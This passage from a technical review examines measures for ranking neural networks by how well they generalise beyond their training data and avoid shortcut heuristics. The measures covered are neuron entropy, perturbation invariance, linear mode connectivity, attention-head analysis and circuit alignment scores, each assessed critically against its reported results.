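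The reasoning assumes that the heuristic is simpler than the intended rule. All the tested heuristics are simple: two colours, ten adjectives, a person's gender and six backgrounds. In Marty and colleagues' experiment, networks with enough data relied on a large collection of random watermarks. Such a network would need varied neurons, and could well have higher entropy than a network that uses shape. The direction of the error would then depend on the heuristic, as it does for norms.

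### Results on planted heuristics and shuffled labels

Each measure had a τ of 1.00 with validation accuracy on both Colored MNIST and Shuffled MNIST, and 0.80 on Sentiment Adjectives. On Shuffled IMDb, τ was 0.60 for entropy and 0.80 for mutual information.

A steady trend across five models is weak evidence by itself, but both measures moved in the direction Bansal and colleagues had predicted on all four sets. If a measure trended steadily for some unrelated reason, and was equally likely to rise or fall on each set, it would match all four predictions one time in 16.

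Sentiment Adjectives is the most informative of the four, because a measure that responded only to memorised labels would have a τ of about 0 there. Entropy instead fell almost steadily, so it must have responded to something else, most likely reliance on the adjectives.

On both planted heuristics, though, entropy dropped most sharply at α = 1, where the heuristic has no exceptions, unlike most natural heuristics. Bansal and colleagues also warn that entropy varies so widely between neurons in the same network that a user may struggle to tell apart two models whose training sets differ in α by 0.5.

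The heuristic affected DistilBERT's entropy mainly in the later layers. Shuffled labels raised its entropy only when β was high, whereas a β of 0.25 clearly raised entropy in the small digit networks. Bansal and colleagues suspect that pretraining constrains DistilBERT, so that it still learns something about the task from partly shuffled labels.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks on photographs of six kinds of animal from the NICO++ dataset. In the unbalanced training set, each animal appeared in only one of the shared backgrounds, such as bears on grass and dogs near water. In the balanced set, every animal appeared in all of these backgrounds. Networks trained on the balanced set had higher entropy in all four blocks of layers and lower mutual information between pairs of neurons, as predicted. Two training sets are too few to score how well the measures rank models.

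The NICO++ test does not quite match the method as described, which calls for inputs similar to the training data. The evaluation images had balanced backgrounds, and if the activations were also measured on those images, the inputs came from Q for the network trained on the unbalanced set. For Bias-in-Bios, Bansal and colleagues likewise analysed a balanced sample of biographies. Such inputs need no labels for the task itself, but balancing them requires knowing the suspected heuristic.

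### Whether the measures are complexity under another name

If shortcuts are simple and memorised examples complex, entropy might be just another complexity measure. To check, Bansal and colleagues computed Pearson correlations, which measure how close two quantities come to a straight-line relationship. They report the sizes of the correlations without their signs:

| | Shuffled MNIST: entropy | Shuffled MNIST: mutual information | Colored MNIST: entropy | Colored MNIST: mutual information |
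|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Path norm | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

On shuffled labels, entropy and mutual information correlate more closely with the norms than with accuracy, so they add little information beyond the norms. On Colored MNIST, they correlate strongly with accuracy but weakly with the norms. Bansal and colleagues conclude that their measures capture more than complexity when a network has learned a heuristic.

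This conclusion is doubtful for the path norm and the Frobenius norm. Entropy ranks the five Colored MNIST settings exactly as accuracy does, and both norms have a τ of 0.80 with accuracy, so each norm's ranking differs from entropy's, or from its exact reverse, in the order of only one pair of settings. A Pearson correlation can still be as low as 0.50 or 0.58 because the sharp drop in entropy at α = 1 makes the relationship less linear without changing the order. A correlation from five points is also very imprecise, and an observed value of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.97.

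The 2-norm gives better support. Its τ with accuracy on Colored MNIST is only −0.20, so its ranking really does differ from entropy's.

### A good network lies between two bad ones

Three hypothetical networks might have average entropies of 2, 3 and 4 bits, where the first relies on a heuristic, the second follows the intended rule and the third has memorised its training examples. Ranking them by entropy can't put the second network first, because the memorising network leads if higher entropy is treated as better and the heuristic network leads if lower entropy is. Mutual information has the same problem, with the order of the networks reversed.

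Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this. They say users must either know which kind of memorisation to expect or have a model that generalises well to compare the others with. Someone who already has such a model has less need for a ranking. Methods of this kind commonly require a reference model. For example, *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) locates "shortcut neurons" by comparing a language model trained on leaked test questions with one not trained on them.

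Bansal and colleagues avoided the problem because they did not rank the two kinds of model together. Each set of models had only one kind of planted fault, so they could reverse the direction between sets.

A fair comparison would also let the norms' direction be chosen for each kind of memorisation, and it is unclear whether Bansal and colleagues did this. They cannot have chosen the better direction separately for each set, because the Frobenius norm's −1.00 on Shuffled IMDb would then have been 1.00.

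The choice of direction makes little difference for two of the norms. On the planted heuristics, the 2-norm does poorly in either direction, and the Frobenius norm's two values have opposite signs, so reversing both would not help. The choice matters more for the path norm, which in the right direction is only one pair of models behind entropy on Colored MNIST.

### The natural heuristic

On Bias-in-Bios, the measures did much worse:

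| Measure | Compression | True-positive-rate gap | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean mutual information | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 2-norm | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With six models, half of all possible orderings have a τ of at least 0.07, and almost a quarter have a τ of at least 0.33. The measures' τ values for the two gaps are therefore what we might expect if the measures carried no information about gender bias.

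Bansal and colleagues point out that the memorisation here is less pronounced and that the criteria agree only weakly with each other. The weak agreement explains little. The τ between any two of the four gaps they computed between men and women is at least 0.60, whereas neither entropy nor mutual information has a τ above 0.33 with any of these gaps.

Both measures do best on compression, which shows how clearly a model represents gender but not whether it uses gender to predict an occupation. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), an important conclusion of recent work on shortcuts is that a classifier may accurately decode information that has no effect on the network's answer. The two gaps measure what the model does with the biographies, and the 2-norm clearly outperforms the other measure on both.

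Even the 0.60 for compression may come only from a difference between two groups of models. Three of the six models appear to have been trained on the original text and three on text without signs of gender, and mutual information clearly separates these groups. Of the 15 pairs of models, nine have one model from each group. If compression also separates the groups, it would order those nine pairs correctly, and ordering just half of the other six correctly would give a τ of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. Entropy was lowest for the model trained on the original, unbalanced text, as predicted, but showed no consistent trend among the others.

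### What an average over neurons can miss

Memorised examples may affect very few neurons. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that memorisation is often located in about five neurons or channels. If five neurons in a layer of 1,000 each gained 3 bits of entropy, the layer's average would rise by 0.015 bits, which would be hard to notice given the wide variation between neurons.

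Results from language models are mixed. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found distinct sets of neurons for memorisation and generalisation in a GPT-2 model and a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model, and could steer the models towards either behaviour by intervening on those neurons. In Du and colleagues' addition network, however, the same neurons served both behaviours and their activation patterns changed little, so the average entropy would probably have changed little too. This would be the right result for ranking, since the network still answered new sums correctly.

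Averaging over pairs can also hide relationships among larger groups. Suppose two neurons switch on and off independently, each on half the time, and a third is on exactly when one of the first two is on and the other is off. Any two of them determine the third, yet each pair has zero mutual information. Bansal and colleagues note that they use pairs only as an approximation to sets of neurons. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) instead uses a measure of such group relationships, but computing it requires searching through many combinations of neurons.

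A deeper problem is that the values can depend on how a network stores its information. Suppose two neurons carry independent coin tosses x and y, each 0 or 1. Each neuron has an entropy of 1 bit, and their mutual information is zero. A second network could store x + y and x − y instead and still compute the same function, because its next layer could undo the change. Each neuron would then have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and their mutual information would be 1 bit. The higher entropy would make the second network look more like one that memorises examples, while the higher mutual information would make it look more like one that relies on a heuristic.

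*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) argues that a statistic meant to describe a model's function should not change in such cases. Not every architecture permits the change. In a layer that sets negative values to zero, the usual function-preserving changes are reordering and rescaling the neurons, and neither alters the entropy. This is an advantage over the 2-norm, which rescaling can change arbitrarily. But the reverse problem remains. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* that scores based only on activations cannot distinguish some robust networks from fragile ones.

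### Other architectures and larger models

Bansal and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers on digits and found the predicted trends at every depth. However, the range of values differed with depth, so a user cannot compare the entropy of a shallow network with that of a deep one. A user can therefore apply the measures only to choose among versions of one architecture.

The largest model in the experiments was RoBERTa, with 123 million weights, and Bansal and colleagues call for more research on how the measures behave as models and datasets grow. Since 2022, no one appears to have replicated their results or applied their two measures to a larger model. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) cite their work in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, a study of memorisation in language models, but say that they "do not test" the result about high entropy.

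In the closest later work, *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) multiply each activation by a gradient that indicates its influence on the output, then squeeze the result to between 0 and 1. A neuron's coverage is roughly the share of this range that training inputs reach often enough. Like entropy, coverage is high when a neuron's values spread widely, but it gives less weight to activity that the network does not use.

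Liu and colleagues tested coverage on four collections of images, each divided into several domains. They trained on all but one domain, scored the network at regular intervals during training, and compared the scores with accuracy on the remaining domain. Averaged over the four collections, the rank correlations were:

| Network | Accuracy on P | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
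| ResNet-50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Larger vision transformer | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Choosing the stage of training with the widest coverage, rather than the highest accuracy on P, improved accuracy on the unseen domain by 0.2 to 1.1 points on average. These results fit the idea that low diversity is a bad sign, but they do not show that coverage can rank separately trained networks. A measure that always favours more diversity would presumably favour networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

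Measurements taken over the course of training may also be more informative than a single measurement. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small convolutional networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that always matched the label. The training data were the same in every run, but only some networks became persistently worse on images without the pixel. Monin used nine quantities, including the training loss, the norm of the weights and the entropy of the output probabilities (not of the neurons), to predict whether this would happen within the next 200 steps.

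For networks that never got worse, a predictor that used only the current values gave a false warning 75–82% of the time. A predictor that also used the average, variability and slope over the last 100 steps did so about 3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues suggest tracking neuron diversity through training in later research, and Monin's result makes that look worthwhile, but architectures would still be difficult to compare. When the decline was near in half the cases and not in the other half, Monin's full predictor was right 74% of the time for convolutional networks but only 58% of the time for fully connected ones.

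## Measures based on perturbed inputs, connected solutions and circuits

Neuron entropy depends on how a network responds to a fixed set of inputs. Researchers have also tried altering the inputs, blending the weights of two networks, examining attention patterns in transformers, and comparing the circuits a network uses for the same class in different kinds of image.

### Predictions on altered copies of an input

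The least demanding of these methods needs only unlabelled inputs and the network's answers. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, make altered copies of each input, for example by cropping an image or replacing some words, and find how often the network gives its most common answer. If q(x′|x) is the distribution of altered copies of x, the score for a network f is

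μ(f, x) = the largest probability, over all classes j, that f(x′) = j when x′ comes from q(x′|x).

μ is estimated from ten perturbed copies of each test input and averaged over the test set. If a network labels nine copies of a photograph "dog" and one "cat", μ is 0.9 for that photograph, whatever the animal really is. The average, also known as neighbourhood invariance, should be higher for networks that generalise better.

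Ng and colleagues tested 3,222 image and text classifiers that differed in settings such as depth, width and dropout. They computed Kendall's τ between the score and accuracy on a shifted test set, then averaged it over combinations of training and test set. The table compares the most successful alteration with a cruder one (flips and crops for images, random word replacement for text) and with the better of two versions of Garg and colleagues' confidence threshold:

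| Networks | Best alteration | Cruder alteration | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Product reviews, convolutional | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Product reviews, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Language inference, convolutional | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Language inference, RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The choice of alteration mattered most for images. RandAugment, a standard collection of random image changes, worked best. Erasing a random patch did no better than flips and crops, and the confidence threshold outperformed both.

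The comparison included only two older complexity measures, the product of the layers' spectral norms and the product of their Frobenius norms. Their correlations with accuracy were close to zero or negative, but the paper does not give the values. The comparison did not include sharpness or the path norm.

Some of the success on text may come from detecting memorised examples. For three of the four text groups, Ng and colleagues trained some networks with 20% or 40% of the labels replaced by random ones, because their accuracy would otherwise have varied too little in most of the experiments. A network that has memorised random labels probably changes its answers more often when the input changes slightly. Memorisation cannot explain all of the success, since τ was still 0.68 for the convolutional review classifiers, which had no added label noise.

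Colored MNIST was one of the test sets, but it provides no evidence about the colour heuristic. All the digit classifiers were trained on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, so they could not have learned that green means 0 to 4. The results also combine Colored MNIST with the other image sets, so there is no separate τ for it.

### Which alterations reveal a heuristic

The score can detect a heuristic only if the alterations disturb it. Take two networks trained on Colored MNIST, one that uses colour and one that uses shape, and suppose that erasing a patch changes the shape network's answer for one copy in ten:

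| Alteration | Score of colour network | Score of shape network |
|---|---|---|
| Erase a random patch | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Recolour each copy green or red at random | 0.62 | 1.0 |

The colour network's answers to the recoloured copies follow the coin tosses, and the more common colour accounts for about 6.2 of ten copies on average, so recolouring exposes the heuristic. Erasing a patch leaves the colour intact, so someone who erased patches instead would choose the wrong network.

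The alteration must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Suppose we alter sentence pairs by swapping the subject and object of the second sentence. "The doctor paid the actor" implies itself but does not imply "The actor paid the doctor". A network that relied on lexical overlap would answer "implies" both times and get a perfect score, while a network that used the grammar would correctly change its answer and score lower.

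A user therefore has to specify the suspected heuristic before choosing an alteration, as with a direct test, although this method needs no labels. A network that always answers "dog" would also get a perfect score, so Ng and colleagues discarded networks that had not fitted their training data.

The score compares networks on one test set and does not show which test set will be harder for a given network. When they ranked test sets for each RoBERTa review classifier, τ was between 0.01 and 0.27, depending on the alteration. They suggest that the best level of invariance differs between kinds of input. The score was also less reliable on very unfamiliar inputs, such as sentence pairs from clinical notes, where τ was at most 0.25 for convolutional networks and 0.54 for RoBERTa.

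### Blending the weights of two networks

A user who has the weights can compare networks without altering any inputs. Take two networks with the same architecture and weights θ_A and θ_B, and blend them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves along a straight line from one network to the other. The two networks are linearly connected if every blend works about as well as the originals. For other pairs, the loss rises partway along the line and then falls again.

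Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this to the hundred BERT models that differ in how far they rely on lexical overlap. They blended every pair in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss L on labelled MNLI validation examples, which come from P. The usual summary is the height of the barrier:

barrier height = largest value, over α, of L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

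They use a stricter quantity, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any segment of the line. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.40, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.40. The barrier height for the whole line is zero, because the loss never rises above 0.40. But between the second and fourth points the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.35, so the convexity gap is 0.15. A ridge separates the two networks, although the loss at first falls along the line from either one.

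A clustering algorithm then divided the models into two groups with small gaps inside each group and larger gaps between them:

| | 88 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 30.1% | 9.6% |

None of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scored above about 16% on HANS examples where the lexical overlap heuristic fails. The clustering used no HANS examples, so the weights and data from P contained information about the heuristic that accuracy on P mostly did not show. Clusters based on the training loss also predicted performance on HANS, so the method may not need validation data.

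Sharpness again did poorly. A model's position relative to the two clusters had a correlation of more than 0.65 in absolute value with its accuracy on these pairs, and Juneja and colleagues report a much weaker correlation for sharpness. This agrees with Andriushchenko and colleagues' near-zero result, although the two teams defined sharpness differently. The plain barrier height had a correlation of 0.49.

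The loss between the models may not be essential to the method, since the ordinary distance between two models' weights also separated the clusters well and predicted performance on HANS. Juneja and colleagues consider that distance may matter more than the ridges, but they find that distance and convexity gap are related differently within clusters than between them.

### Clusters have no good or bad end

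The calculation groups the models without marking either cluster as better. The comparison even tends to reverse for the constituent heuristic, which assumes that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit in it. Models that resisted this heuristic tended to belong to the smaller cluster. Neither cluster's models had learned the intended rule. Juneja and colleagues interpret the larger cluster as models that use grammatical structure, sometimes wrongly, and the smaller one as models that treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

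Choosing a model from the main cluster is not safe either. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned 48 BERT models to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The only model outside the main cluster performed best on sentences from unfamiliar linguistics papers.

Someone therefore has to test at least one model from each cluster on labelled exceptions. If labelling exceptions takes a lot of work and the clusters are clear, a few tests could indicate how the remaining models behave. Many models would still be unranked, because models in the same cluster can differ considerably. Among the 88 models in the larger cluster, accuracy on examples where lexical overlap fails had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

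The clusters may also mainly separate better models from worse ones. Juneja and colleagues have evidence against this on MNLI, where the clusters' scores overlap less on lexical overlap examples than on ordinary accuracy. The evidence is weaker for the task of recognising questions that mean the same thing. The clusters' average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.879 and 0.872 on ordinary data, and 0.436 and 0.424 on pairs with rearranged words. Relative to the variation between models, the difference was clearer on ordinary data.

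Clear clusters may also be uncommon. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI did not form any, and BERT's clusters largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the final classification layer on its own before fine-tuning the rest. Earlier research they cite found that most image classifiers that start from the same pretrained weights are linearly connected. The method also only works on networks with matching weights, so it cannot compare two architectures.

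### Attention heads that track nested brackets

A more specific approach is to look inside a network for signs of a particular rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. By the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones:

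| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | valid | valid | training |
| `()))` | invalid | invalid | training |
| `))((` | valid | invalid | shifted test only |

All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on fresh strings like those in training, but their results on the 1,000 shifted strings differed widely. Sixty-six networks classified every shifted string as valid, as the counting rule requires, and 28 classified at least 90% of them as invalid, as the nesting rule requires. Many of the others were in between.

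Another 18 networks followed neither rule on the shifted strings and instead called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket. This heuristic would misclassify half of the invalid strings in the training set, so the networks cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that it is left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay. Checking exceptions within P would not reveal the heuristic, because these networks would pass that test and still follow the heuristic on Q.

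Li and colleagues examined a network's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. Attention heads are units that control how much information each position in a string takes from earlier positions. They looked at each head's attention at the marker that ends each string, where the network gives its answer. In the string `()))`, closing brackets outnumber opening ones at the third and fourth positions, which breaks the nesting rule. A head that gives the four brackets attention of 0.05, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.50 clearly separates those two positions from the others. A head that favours the first two positions would separate them equally well. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking nesting if it made this separation in at least 80% of the relevant training-like strings.

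Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one such head followed the nesting rule, judged by a cut-off of 50% accuracy on the shifted strings. Of the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. One-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the rule.

### Predicting the rule for unseen networks

Li and colleagues then made predictions for networks that they had held out. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared the heads with a predictor based on general attention statistics, such as how much attention goes to the last tenth of a string, and with one that used only the network's depth, width and weight decay:

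| Information used | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor had been trained on other networks with the same settings, the settings alone gave the best predictions. The heads became useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, and the settings predicted little better than chance. Only six of the nine combinations contained both kinds of network and could be scored, so 0.73 is a fairly rough estimate.

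A second task avoids the problem of settings because its 79 language models share the same settings and differ essentially only in their random seeds, much like the BERT models. Each model turns statements into questions, for example "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would wrongly begin this question with "Doesn't". In the training sentences the first auxiliary is always the right one to move, so this rule and the correct one give the same questions.

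Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produces the question. These heads predicted the grammatical rule with an AUROC of 0.76. Their other figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head followed the grammatical rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. This helps distinguish models that have identical training settings and perfect accuracy on P, but about a quarter of the models with the head still used the wrong rule.

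The method depends on prior knowledge, since Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules when they defined the heads. The general statistics do not refer to nesting, but the predictor still had to be trained on networks whose behaviour on Q was already known. Li and colleagues also warn that such patterns may be harder to find in larger models, where single heads matter less, and in tasks where nobody knows the possible rules.

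### A predictive head may not cause the behaviour

It would be natural to assume that the heads carry out the nesting rule. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head in a network to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols, which removes any tracking of brackets. They sorted the heads into two types:

- Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule.
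- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the last symbol is one of them, and to the other positions if it is not.

In networks with violation-detecting heads, flattening the attention made the network worse at nesting. In networks with sign-matching heads, it made the network better, so those heads had hindered the rule they predicted. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed use of the grammatical rule by less than one percentage point.

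Li and colleagues found the reversal when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on the shifted strings, where about a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-like strings switched to favouring violations. But when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on training-like strings, which is all an evaluator with data from P could do, flattening the attention tended to reduce nesting for both types.

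Flattening also lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6 points on average, and its effects on the two kinds of string correlated at just 0.24. The networks evidently had other ways to classify familiar strings. Showing that a component is unimportant on P is therefore weak evidence about its role on Q.

Causes can still be better predictors than mere correlates. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict whether a language model will answer correctly on tasks including symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. They first identify variables inside the model that determine its answers. In the question about the crush of Adam's mentor, one such variable might be the mentor's identity.

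Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has formed the key variables, and value probing uses the values of those variables to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Both methods work well on familiar inputs, and on shifted inputs they outperform methods that choose internal features without regard to their causal role.

The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network will follow, while Huang and colleagues predict whether single answers are correct. To rank models with Huang and colleagues' approach, a user could average the predictions over unlabelled inputs from Q. This might detect a shortcut, since a model that uses one may never form the variables that the intended rule requires. But someone has to identify those variables first, and a model that follows a different mechanism may not have them in a comparable form.

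### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee and colleagues compare whole circuits, and without needing a named rule. Their Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is based on the idea that a robust image classifier should recognise dogs in much the same way in photographs and cartoons. They compute it in five steps:

1. Take a pretrained network, freeze its weights, and train small added layers called adapters on images from the source domains.
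2. For each class and domain, switch off the adapters' units one at a time and record how much the score for the correct class changes. Keep the units with the largest effects, by default 30 per layer.
3. Switch off each of these units again and record the effect on the selected units in the next layer. Draw a connection wherever the effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Compare the resulting circuits from two domains with a graph kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two networks of connections from 0 to 1.
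5. Combine these similarities into one score.

For vision transformers, the circuits also include attention heads. If S_ij is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other,

CAS = average of S_ii over all classes − average of S_ij over all pairs of different classes.

Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and cartoons have a similarity of 0.8, and those for horses 0.7. If the similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.2 and 0.3, CAS is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The score falls if the network's circuit for cartoon dogs becomes less like its circuit for photographed dogs or more like its circuit for photographed horses.

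Steps 2 and 3 of CAS use labelled images of every class from at least two source domains, although Banerjee and colleagues describe CAS as a prediction from weights alone. CAS does not need images from the domain where the user wants to predict accuracy.

They tested CAS on 48 networks for each of three image collections. The networks combined four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. Each time, the networks learned from all but one domain, and the researchers compared the average CAS between the source domains with accuracy on the remaining one. These are the rank correlations (Spearman's ρ):

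| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on P | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Best activation-similarity score | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The activation-similarity score in the table is CKA, which measures how similar a network's last-layer activations are in two domains. Two related scores did much worse, with 0.23 and 0.14 on PACS. CAS beats accuracy on P by 0.14 to 0.17. That comparison is more relevant to someone choosing a network, since accuracy on P takes almost no computation.

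Circuit extraction seems reliable enough. When Banerjee and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits from different samples of the same PACS domain, the circuits differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.501 between domains.

The 0.88 is probably somewhat higher than a user would get in practice, because the default number of units, threshold and adapter size are the values that gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the held-out domains. A user without labels from Q could not have found them that way. The best number of units also varied between collections: 30 on PACS, 60 on Office-Home and 164 on DomainNet. But the advantage does not depend on perfect tuning. On PACS, almost every setting tested gave at least 0.79, and only circuits with five units per layer, at 0.71, fell below accuracy on P.

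The choice of networks is a more serious concern. Ordinary training consistently produced low CAS and low accuracy, while invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises rules that vary between domains, produced high values of both. A score could therefore rank the networks well largely because it differs between training methods. The set of networks also looks unusual, since ordinary training is often the best method on benchmarks of this kind.

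CAS ranked networks well within each training method, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96, but those networks had different architectures. Banerjee and colleagues expect CAS to need many more domains to distinguish two ordinarily trained networks that differ only in their initial weights or regularisation. They did not test this case, which is close to the problem that the BERT models pose.

### What the theorem about activations proves

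CAS compares circuits, and Banerjee and colleagues justify this with their theorem that activation-based scores cannot separate some robust networks from fragile ones. To prove it, they start with a set of circuits that match a reference exactly and reroute the computation through other units, which changes the connections but not the last hidden layer's activations. Any score computed from those activations is therefore the same for both versions.

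The two versions have to agree only on inputs from the source distribution, P, and may behave differently on Q. The theorem would have little practical meaning otherwise, because two networks that agreed on every input would have the same accuracy on every Q, and no measure should rank one above the other. The theorem is thus close to the general limit on what anyone can learn from a network's answers on P, but it also covers the last hidden layer.

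Banerjee and colleagues also use "fragile" in a special sense in the proof, to mean that the circuits have changed, not that the network makes more mistakes. They do not construct a distribution on which the rerouted version has lower accuracy, so the theorem does not show that activation-based scores misjudge accuracy on Q.

The proof does not cover every score that uses activations, either. Rerouting may change the activations of earlier layers even if those of the last layer stay the same, so a measure such as neuron entropy, which averages over all the hidden neurons, could differ between the two versions. The proof also leaves out activations recorded on inputs from Q. It is therefore weaker evidence against neuron entropy than its general wording suggests.

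Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a measure must distinguish networks that compute the same function through different circuits. This requirement is questionable too. Distinguishing the networks may help if they differ somewhere on Q, but it is a defect if they agree everywhere, just as it is a defect of the 2-norm that it changes when the weights are rescaled without changing the function. Banerjee and colleagues also treat redundant rerouting as harmless when they argue that a perfectly accurate network must have matching circuits, yet it counts as a failure under the theorem.

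### The assumed link between circuits and accuracy

A further theorem concerns the ranking itself. Suppose that domains are independent draws from some distribution of domains, and that network A has a higher average CAS than network B over all of them. If m is the difference between their averages, and σ is the standard deviation of the difference from one domain to another, then with M sampled domains

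probability of ranking A below B ≤ σ² / (M × m²).

With the three source domains of PACS and σ equal to m, the limit is about 33%, which is a weak guarantee. With 30 domains it would be about 3%. In the paper's experiments, the correlation between CAS and accuracy was only about 0.4 to 0.5 when CAS came from a single domain, and it rose with the number of domains.

This result shows only that the estimated CAS approaches its long-run average. To conclude that CAS eventually ranks the networks correctly by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one network is more accurate than another over the distribution of domains, its average CAS is also higher. They do not prove this assumption, apart from an argument about networks with perfect accuracy, but test it on the 48 networks. A correlation of 0.88 supports a strong tendency, but the assumption would require a correlation of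 1 given enough domains. They report that the misordered pairs are mostly networks with very similar accuracy.

The test involved changes of style, such as from photographs to sketches, and nobody planted a heuristic or checked which features the networks used. A heuristic that works in every source domain could make the score misleading. Suppose the source domains are digits in several styles of handwriting, with 0 to 4 always in green and 5 to 9 always in red. A colour network can use almost the same circuit for green digits in every style. A shape network must handle different strokes, so its circuits may vary more. CAS would then rank the colour network first.
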